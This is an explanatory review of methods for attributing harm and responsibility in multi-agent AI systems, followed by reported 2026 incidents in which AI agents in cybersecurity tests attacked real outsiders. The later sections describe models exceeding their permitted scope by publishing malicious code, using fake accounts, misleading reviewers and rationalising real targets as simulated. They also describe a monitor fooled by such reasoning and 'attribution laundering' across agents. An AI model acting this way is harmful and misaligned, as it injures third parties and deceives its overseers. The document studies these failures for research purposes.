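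The low scores may also have been partly due to the benchmark. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step that they thought had led to failure in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, an expert who thinks an agent should have searched the web first will mark a different step from one who is happy for it to start by writing code. When the researchers sampled several answers from a language model, the answers covered many of the experts' views. They conclude that models had seemed so poor at the task because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

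Experts don't always disagree this much. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 486 failed runs, and at least two of them agreed in 98.2 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and 91.9 per cent on a set of longer programming tasks. Agreement between two out of three is a weaker standard than unanimity, and choosing one critical error leaves less room for disagreement than marking every bad step.

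The critical errors in these runs often came in the middle or later, while those in Who&When tend to come early, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026). A method that mostly guessed early steps would therefore look better on Who&When than it should. The paper uses a statistical technique to produce a set of candidate steps instead of a single guess, with a chosen probability that the set includes the decisive step.

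### Inserting errors on purpose

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' opinions by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and inserting an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only runs in which the error turned success into failure.

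The inserted error is meant to be a but-for cause of the failure, meaning that the run would have succeeded without it. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about overdetermination, where no single correction would save the run. More than one correction might still work, since the agent could have noticed the error later and recovered. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs have more than one acceptable answer.

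Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) finds surface cues in *Who&When Pro* that can reveal the answer. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural failures, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time does as well as GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier does better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors and worse on the natural failures, so which method scores higher depends on the proportion of each. *RecordRoute* (2026) tests its method for locating errors on natural failures from two other benchmarks.

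*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tries to work without any step labels, because they are costly and often ambiguous. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a language model judge whether repairing a step would have saved the run. If several repairs would each have worked, fixed rules favour the step that introduced the error over steps that merely passed it on. These rules are sensible for debugging, but they choose between steps that the counterfactuals don't distinguish.

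### Rerunning the agent

Most of these methods rely on a model's reading of the record. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent instead. It keeps everything before a given step, has the same agent choose again at that step, and lets it continue to the end. Repeating this many times shows how much the chance of a bad outcome depends on that step.

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund, and tells the customer. Issuing the refund only carries out the earlier decision, so having the agent choose that step again doesn't change the outcome.

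However, rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it. Suppose the agent decides to refund in 30 per cent of reruns. Starting again from the order lookup will prevent the refund 70 per cent of the time, even if the lookup was irrelevant, because the agent makes the refund decision again. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference.

This rule gives an odd answer in cases of overdetermination. Suppose the program gives each drug with a probability of 30 per cent, independently, and gave both. If it chose again on both Monday and Tuesday, the chance of damage would fall from 100 to 51 per cent. Choosing again only on Tuesday would leave the chance at 100 per cent, because the patient has already had drug A. The rule therefore picks only Monday's step, although drug B was just as dangerous.

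Shah divides responsibility between steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages the difference each step makes when it switches from the alternative to what actually happened, over every order in which the steps could switch. For the two drugs, whichever switches first does all 10 units of damage, so each is assigned 5.

Here are the results for the kidney cases, using no drug as the alternative for the Shapley value:

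| Case | Remove one step | Default follows each step | Actual-cause definition | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both drugs, either sufficient | 0 each | 10 for A, 0 for B | 10 for the pair | 5 each |
| Drug A forestalls drug B | 0 for A | 10 for A | 10 for A | 10 for A |
| 60 doses, damage at 50 | 0 each | 10 for the 50th | 10 for any 11 | 0.17 each |
| 50 doses, damage at 50 | 10 each | 10 for the 50th | 10 each | 0.2 each |

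The Shapley values always add up to the whole loss, and identical doses get equal shares. But a low share does not mean a step was safe. If the program had given 1,000 doses, each would have a share of only 0.01. Stopping an agent before it reaches the threshold requires tracking the total, for example with Chen's rising charges.

Shah tested the method on small artificial models with known answers. In one, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps out of three both went wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about zero, and the total was very close to the correct 0.91. This shows that the calculation works, but it doesn't show that the method will find the right step in a long run by a real agent. Calculating Shapley values exactly can take exponential time, so Shah estimates them from a sample of orderings.

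Each rerun also introduces new randomness, so the method measures how a step affects the chance of a bad outcome, not whether this particular run would have gone well had the step been different. Keeping the randomness the same would better isolate the step's effect, but Shah notes that this is hard once the agent's conversations diverge. The method also requires simulated tools, because rerunning the agent with real ones could send the same payment hundreds of times.

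This approach has more trouble with preemption within the agent's own policy. If the program gives drug B whenever it hasn't given drug A, the kidneys fail in every rerun, so no step makes a difference. The policy as a whole is at fault. Shah's system can also replace the agent with a different model from a chosen step onward, and if the replacement gives neither drug, the comparison shows the harm.

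## Harm that passes through other agents

An agent's action can also cause harm through what other people and programs do next. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's AI system recommends drug C for an infection on Monday. The clinician prescribes it, and on Thursday the patient's kidneys fail, a loss of 10 units of welfare. The AI could have recommended drug E, which carries a prominent warning about the kidneys. The clinician would then have given extra fluids on Tuesday, the AI would have recommended a lower dose on Wednesday, and the patient would have lost only 2 units.

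| Monday's drug | Decisions on Tuesday and Wednesday | Patient's loss |
|---|---|---|
| C | what the clinician and the AI did | 10 |
| E | what they would have done after E | 2 |
| C | what they would have done after E | 4 |
| E | what they did after C | 7 |

With E as the default, recommending C did 8 units of harm. Changing only the drug would have made the patient 3 units better off. The other 5 units of harm came about because nobody took precautions, so it isn't obvious that all 8 should be attributed to Monday's recommendation.

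### Counting only some of the effects

Path-specific harm, which Richens and colleagues use for preemption, can exclude effects that run through other people's choices. Let g be the set of causal links that count. The formula is the same as for ordinary harm, except that Y_ā becomes Y_ā,g, the outcome if the default action makes a difference only along the links in g. Along every other link, variables respond as they did to the actual action. If g excludes the links to Tuesday's and Wednesday's decisions, we compute the outcome of drug E with those decisions unchanged, and the harm of recommending C is 3.

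Leaving out a causal path is sometimes clearly right. In one example from Richens and colleagues, the patients in a trial who get no treatment receive additional care instead. To find out how good the treatment itself is, one has to exclude its effect on the care that patients receive. The formula doesn't determine which paths to exclude, and Richens and colleagues leave that choice to whoever is asking the question.

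The clinician also made a choice on Monday, by writing the prescription. If effects through that choice don't count either, the adviser's recommendation did no harm, and no recommendation to a clinician who has the final say could do any. The same problem arises with the arms trader, whose sales do all their damage through the dictator's choices.

Richens and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which an agent has a high harm aversion for harm it does directly and a lower one for harm that other agents pass on. But the two kinds of harm overlap. In the hospital case, the direct harm is 3 and the harm through later decisions is 6 (the difference between losing 10 and losing 4). These add up to 9, but the total harm is only 8, because the precautions save 6 units with drug C and only 5 with drug E.

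### Dividing an effect between agents and the environment

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found a way to divide the effect without any overlap. Let τ be the recorded course of events, Y its outcome, and Y_a the outcome if the agent had taken action a instead. Let Y_I be the outcome if the agent had kept its original action but everyone had later acted as they would have done after a. Then

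E[Y_a | τ] − Y = (E[Y_I | τ] − Y) + (E[Y_a | τ] − E[Y_I | τ])

The proof consists of adding and subtracting E[Y_I | τ]. The first bracket is the part of the effect that passes through later actions, and the second is the part that passes through the environment. In the hospital case, the environment is the patient's body, and the two parts are 6 and 2.

The environment's part is 2, not 3, because it compares the drugs while the precautions are in place. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe it as the effect of switching from a back to the original action, with the sign reversed. The more obvious measure is the effect of switching from the original action to a while everyone else acts as they really did. That gives 3, and the parts then don't sum to the total effect.

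They then use the Shapley value again to divide the agents' part between agents instead of steps. Suppose that with drug C, extra fluids alone would have saved 1 unit, a lower dose alone 3, and both together 6. The clinician's share is the average of 1 and 6 − 3, which is 2. The AI's share is the average of 3 and 6 − 1, which is 4. So half of the 8 units came through the AI's own later advice.

These figures depend on what "the clinician's response" means. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) shows that path-specific effects can miss this response. It describes a clinician who ignores the AI's recommendations but takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. If one blocks the effect of the AI's action on the patient, the patient's condition never changes, so the clinician never reacts and the path-specific effect is zero. The paper's measure therefore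 uses three imagined worlds. In the first, the AI takes the alternative action, and in the second, it takes the action it really took. In the third, the AI's actions come from the second world and the clinician's actions, including any decision to take over, come from the first.

The environment's part also divides, between the successive states of the patient:

share of state k = (variance removed by knowing the luck at step k ÷ total variance) × environment's part

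The variance here is the variance of the environment's part, given the record. The steps' shares of it add up to the whole as long as some uncertainty remains. However, they measure how much each step adds to the uncertainty, which can be very different from how much it adds to the damage. If a drug was certain to injure the kidneys on Tuesday, and how well they would recover depended on chance events on Wednesday, Wednesday would get the entire share.

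### Results for sepsis and a gridworld

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method on simulated sepsis patients. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician can override it. In one case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later failed. Vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, would have had an 82 per cent chance of success. Because the treatment failed, the harm by the usual formula is also 0.82, with vasopressors as the default. The method attributed 45.6 per cent of the effect to later actions by the clinician and the AI, and 54.4 per cent to changes in the patient, with almost all of the latter attributed to the patient's state at step 13.

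This division could affect how much blame the clinician deserves. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that we might expect a clinician to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to it. The clinician would then get 73.5 per cent of the blame, including 19.1 per cent for the clinician's own later responses. The remaining 26.5 per cent is the share of the AI's later responses.

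They also generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 changes to a single action that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When they measured the clinician's and the AI's effects separately, the sum differed from the agents' combined part of the effect by up to 95 per cent. The Shapley shares always added up to that combined part.

The clinician's share fell as their trust in the AI rose, and reached zero for a clinician who never overrode it. This correctly describes how the effect was transmitted, since such a clinician accepts whatever the AI recommends. But it is a perverse measure of fault, because a clinician whose job is to check the AI could reduce their share to zero by not checking.

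In the other test, a language model instructed two robots to fetch objects and deliver them across a grid. It told the second robot to take a pink object, and the researchers asked what would have happened if the robot had disobeyed and taken a green one. In one replay, the team's reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0. But the part of this change attributed to the agents is negative, because it is calculated with the robot taking the green route while still carrying the pink object. The robot would then incur a penalty of at least 30 on each of four squares, instead of the 25 it incurred on each of four others. When the parts have opposite signs, it makes no sense to express them as percentages of the total change.

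If the language model had told the robot to take the green object, the total effect would have been the same, but all of it would have gone through the robot's response and none through the environment. The language model can't move anything itself, so it would never be responsible for any damage under a rule that counted only direct effects.

All these results assume noise monotonicity: outcomes have a fixed order, and a higher noise value never leads to a lower outcome. The researchers reached similar conclusions when they repeated the sepsis tests with five other orders, but those tests still assumed noise monotonicity. When there are only two outcomes, a model that makes this assumption would miss the harm of treatment 2, just as the Gumbel-max model does.

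### Who could have prevented the harm

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call an agent counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A clinician who never checks the AI but can always override it has such a strategy. The AI doesn't, because the clinician could have rejected even a perfect recommendation. By this definition, only the clinician is responsible, however bad the AI's advice was.

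In Jiang and Naumov's first example, a real accident, Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry behind ran into his car and broke his neck. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so only the uncle could have prevented the collision, by driving on. Their definition therefore makes him the only one responsible. But he had been trying to obey the law, and few people would blame him, so responsibility in this sense is at most part of what makes someone blameworthy.

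Sometimes several agents are responsible for the same harm. If two factories pollute a river and the fish die only when both pollute, either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and consider it a defect, because each factory can blame the other.

Sometimes no agent is responsible for a harm, which is called a responsibility gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both the clemency board and the governor support it. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone. The same gap can occur in a hospital when a patient will survive only if an AI suggests an unusual antidote and the clinician agrees to use it. If the AI doesn't suggest it, the clinician has nothing to approve, and the AI could not have guaranteed approval.

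Having agents act in turn can close a responsibility gap. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition in which Ann and one of the men must wear the same colour. If all three choose independently and their colours clash, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible for a clash, because she can always match one of the men. If she chooses first, both men are responsible, because either could have matched her. But no order closes the gap in the clemency case or removes diffusion that already exists when everyone acts at once. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking a large system for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard, even if each agent acts only once.

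*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives a sequential case in which someone seems to be at fault despite a responsibility gap. Three factories around three lakes must each dump waste into one of the two lakes they can reach, and two loads in one lake kill its fish. The first factory uses lake A and the second uses lake C. The third can reach only A and C, so the harm is certain. The second factory could not have guaranteed a good result, since the third might have chosen A even if the second had used lake B, but by using C it removed the last chance of avoiding the harm.

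This is a different kind of responsibility, called seeing to harm. When agents act one at a time, only one of them can remove the last chance to avoid harm, so at most one agent per course of events is responsible in this sense. Counterfactual responsibility has no such limit, and Mohsen and Naumov use it to define k-oversight. A system has k-oversight if, for every harmful outcome, at least k agents are counterfactually responsible.

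In Mohsen and Naumov's example, six factories dump in turn, and a lake's fish die after four loads. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can keep all the fish alive by spreading its loads evenly, whatever the other does, so the system is safe even if one agent malfunctions. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, a division among just k agents does too, and they give a fast algorithm for finding one.

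Having a second agent who can prevent the harm is a safeguard here, though Jiang and Naumov consider it a defect. Both views can be right, because the second agent is useful before the harm occurs, even if its presence gives each agent an excuse afterwards.

### When nobody can guarantee safety

A standard based on guarantees is of little use when actions are unreliable. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two cars approach a junction in snow and will crash unless at least one of them stops. When braking, the first car fails to stop 20 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. Neither car can guarantee safety, so if neither brakes and they crash, neither is counterfactually responsible in the strict sense.

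Mu and Najib use the Shapley value here as well. For each set of cars, they calculate the chance of a crash if those cars act as they did and the rest do their best to avoid one:

| Cars that act as they did | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First only | 0.60 |
| Second only | 0.20 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The first car's share is the average of 0.60 − 0.12 and 1.00 − 0.20, which is 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that no one could have avoided. The first car has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping.

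This gives an agent a reason to be less capable. If the first driver had removed the car's brakes before setting out, that car's share would be zero, unless the model also included the decision to remove them.

### Harm that no single agent could have stopped

Many interchangeable agents can do harm together without any one of them making a difference. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, warn that a system of AI agents could exploit this by spreading a harmful act over redundant agents until removing any one of them would change nothing. They call the tactic attribution laundering. Let v(S) be how much the chance of the harm would fall if one removed every agent in the set S and let the rest adjust. Their measure is

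ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v for each agent alone) ÷ v(all agents)

If any one of ten programs would have leaked a database on its own, removing one doesn't prevent the leak but removing all ten does, so ρ is 1. If three programs form a chain and removing any one would have prevented the harm, ρ is (1 − 3) ÷ 1 = −2. A ρ near 1 indicates that the harm came from the combination of programs.

Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the measure or studied how it behaves when a system is only partly redundant. A simple case shows that it can fail. Suppose one program steals a password and either of two others would have used it to take money. Removing the thief prevents the harm, but removing only one of the other two does not, so ρ is (1 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0. A lone culprit would also give 0, so the measure does not detect the redundant pair.

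### What an agent can use before it acts

An agent choosing an action can't use a measure that depends on the outcome. The sepsis decomposition starts from a recorded failure, and ρ requires replaying an incident many times, so both are suited to investigating harm afterward. The 2023 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues also defines a version of its measure that compares two possible actions without a recorded outcome. That version still needs a causal model, including a model of how the other agents would respond.

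With such a model, an agent should normally count the whole expected effect of its action, including the effect of what others will do. But it can sometimes find a better option if it knows how much of that effect passes through other agents. If drug E is out of stock, for example, the hospital's AI can still save the patient 6 of the 8 units by recommending drug C together with extra fluids and a lower dose later.

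Mu and Najib's shares of responsibility depend on the agents' strategies, not on the result, so an agent can also calculate them in advance. In their model, each agent weighs its expected reward against its share of responsibility. They show how to compute the equilibria, in which no agent could do better by changing its strategy alone.

For redundant groups, Sardianos and colleagues propose a warning sign that is available before the harm occurs. If interchangeable programs influence a pending action and the influence does not all pass through any one of them, the system holds the action until a human approves it. They admit that this would also flag systems with harmless backups, and they have not built or tested the design.

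Giving less weight to harm that passes through others is riskier, because it rewards an agent for getting someone else to do the damage. If λ is 2 for direct harm and 0.5 for indirect harm, an agent gets a penalty of 20 for doing 10 units of harm itself, but only 5 for persuading another program to do it.

People don't consistently excuse whoever gives the instructions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged cases in which a human told an AI to hack bank accounts for profit, or an AI gave a human the same instruction. When the agents had little autonomy, participants blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. When the agents had a medium level of autonomy, participants blamed whichever one did the hacking. Only the second pattern is what we would expect if people blamed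 agents less for harm they cause through others.

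## How language-model agents act on harm they could foresee

Agents built on language models carry out long tasks by writing out their reasoning and issuing commands to a computer. They don't normally calculate harm against a baseline, so whether they avoid it depends on what they learned in training. When such an agent harms someone, it may have failed to foresee the harm, foreseen it but mistaken the victim for part of a simulation, or foreseen real harm and gone ahead anyway. Better predictions would help only in the first case. Several incidents in 2026 gave researchers a chance to find out which of these had happened.

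### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block attacks. UK AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. It did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

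In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no connection to the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an honest mistake while trying to add the code again. The maintainer never approved the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

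During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the researchers still didn't know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

### Replaying the decision to attack

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers first replaced wording in the summary that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the agent was on the live internet, that the developer was outside the exercise, and that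 the attack would affect real people.

The researchers either let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the developer and the rules. A simulator without internet access supplied the computer's responses. They ran 25 continuations per model at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. The design resembles the reruns used to find an agent's decisive step, except that it changes the agent's information instead of its action.

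After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run.

The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A direct prohibition therefore worked most of the time, whereas information about harm did not. The summary may partly explain why the model continued, because it listed the attack among the possible next steps even with the clarifications. But the model had the same summary when it answered the questions correctly.

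Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in conditions where they answered that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the developer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

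### What the models wrote while attacking

A correct answer to a direct question shows that a model can recognise the harm, but not that it did so during the attack. The reasoning it wrote while attacking is better evidence, though a model may not write down everything that influences it. In the replay, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

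When models mentioned harm, they often added that the people or the environment were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 arguments for this that they considered clearly invalid. They asked the models whether the developer was real and counted how often each argument appeared. In one, the model inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such files. Another was the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution, so the developer must be part of the exercise.

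Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones. All of its invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. In runs with all 16 clarifications, it became more likely to say the developer was simulated as the attack went on. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 of these runs. It judged that the evidence counted against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 runs, and in favour of a link in only one.

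The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

Anthropic had found similar behaviour in its own tests. In September 2026, it assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then accessed a real company's database.

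In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. To test this, it showed each of the computer's responses from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such signs at only 1 per cent of its steps.

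Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of answers shortly after it settled on its plan, but in close to zero per cent by the time it published the package.

In another experiment, Anthropic added evidence of a real setting just before the model committed to the plan. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

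A warning also lost much of its effect within a few turns. The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but in 40 per cent when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

### Small probabilities of real harm

Possible harm matters even when an agent isn't sure that its target is real. In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent when asked why it was continuing. Across all the cases where it had admitted some chance of harm and was asked this question, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

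Suppose an attack would reduce a real victim's welfare by 100 units. At a probability of 5 per cent, the expected harm is 5 units. An agent with a harm aversion of λ = 2 would count this as a loss of 15 (the 5 units plus a penalty of twice that), so it would attack only if solving the exercise were worth more than 15. At 1 per cent, the loss falls to 3. An explicit harm penalty based on the model's own probabilities would therefore have offered limited protection, because the model could have lowered the penalty by reasoning its way to a lower estimate.

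### Other models in the same incidents

An unreleased Anthropic research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a replica of the internet. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. That may have been luck, since the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. When Anthropic inserted into the model's reasoning a statement that the setting was real, the model stopped every time.

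Anthropic also replayed the moment when this model's assigned target went offline, this time giving it a command to end a broken task without penalty. The model used the command in every replay.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model was significantly less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

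### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, by which it means a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide evidence, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The finding about concealment does not cover the UK AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 misled the people reviewing its code. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic rated that incident about as serious as the others.

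Some of these conclusions rest entirely on Anthropic's own account. It says that it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, that it could not identify a single cause in training, and that biased reasoning has become less common in its newer models. Outsiders can more easily check its reading of the Mythos 5 incident, because it published the transcript. It has also given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to conduct its own investigation.

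### A test with 100 scenarios

Replays of one incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario began with a cybersecurity challenge, a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts. They recorded how far the agent went towards attacking an outsider, from investigating one to trying to deliver malicious code.

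| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
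| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is weak evidence of restraint, since its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because a length limit cut most of its runs short.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better in these scenarios than in the replay. One reason is that the replay also counted preparations for an attack. Another may be that the replay began with an attack already under way, while these scenarios began with a failed attempt at a legitimate task. The second explanation fits XenoSpectrum's account of the October findings, in which recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

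Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Newer Claude models clearly attack less in these tests, but the reason is uncertain. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment (whether they act as intended) was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects such a test might behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

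### Which failure the evidence supports

The models could usually recognise the harm when asked, so an inability to foresee it explains little of this behaviour. Failure to think about the harm explains more, since many attacking runs contain no reasoning about it and the models may not have considered it while working on the task.

A sincere belief that the setting was unreal does not explain Mythos 5's actions well, because evidence that changed what it said about the setting mostly did not change what it did. In the 100 scenarios, every model except GPT-6 Astra also said more often that the internet services it was using were real than that they were simulated. The belief better explains the actions of the unreleased research model, which reliably stopped once it stated in its reasoning that the setting was real. The tests can't show whether the belief explains GPT-6 Astra's actions. It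 mentioned real-world harm in 99 per cent of its attacks, but in 89 per cent of all its runs it also said, correctly, that the computer's responses were fabricated.

The evidence best supports the explanation that Mythos 5 could foresee the harm but failed to act on it. It is less clear how often the model weighed the harm and dismissed it, and how often it never considered it. In the 100 scenarios, its reasoning mentioned real-world harm in 40 per cent of its attacks.

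Mythos 5's answers about harm got worse as it became more committed to its plan, so asking an agent about harm before each step may not be reliable. A fresh copy that saw only the computer's responses judged them much more accurately, so it could be a better source of the risk estimates needed to penalize each action relative to a safe default. Hiding the agent's reasoning from whatever makes the estimates may be important. A monitor that Anthropic tested read this reasoning after the event and missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated.
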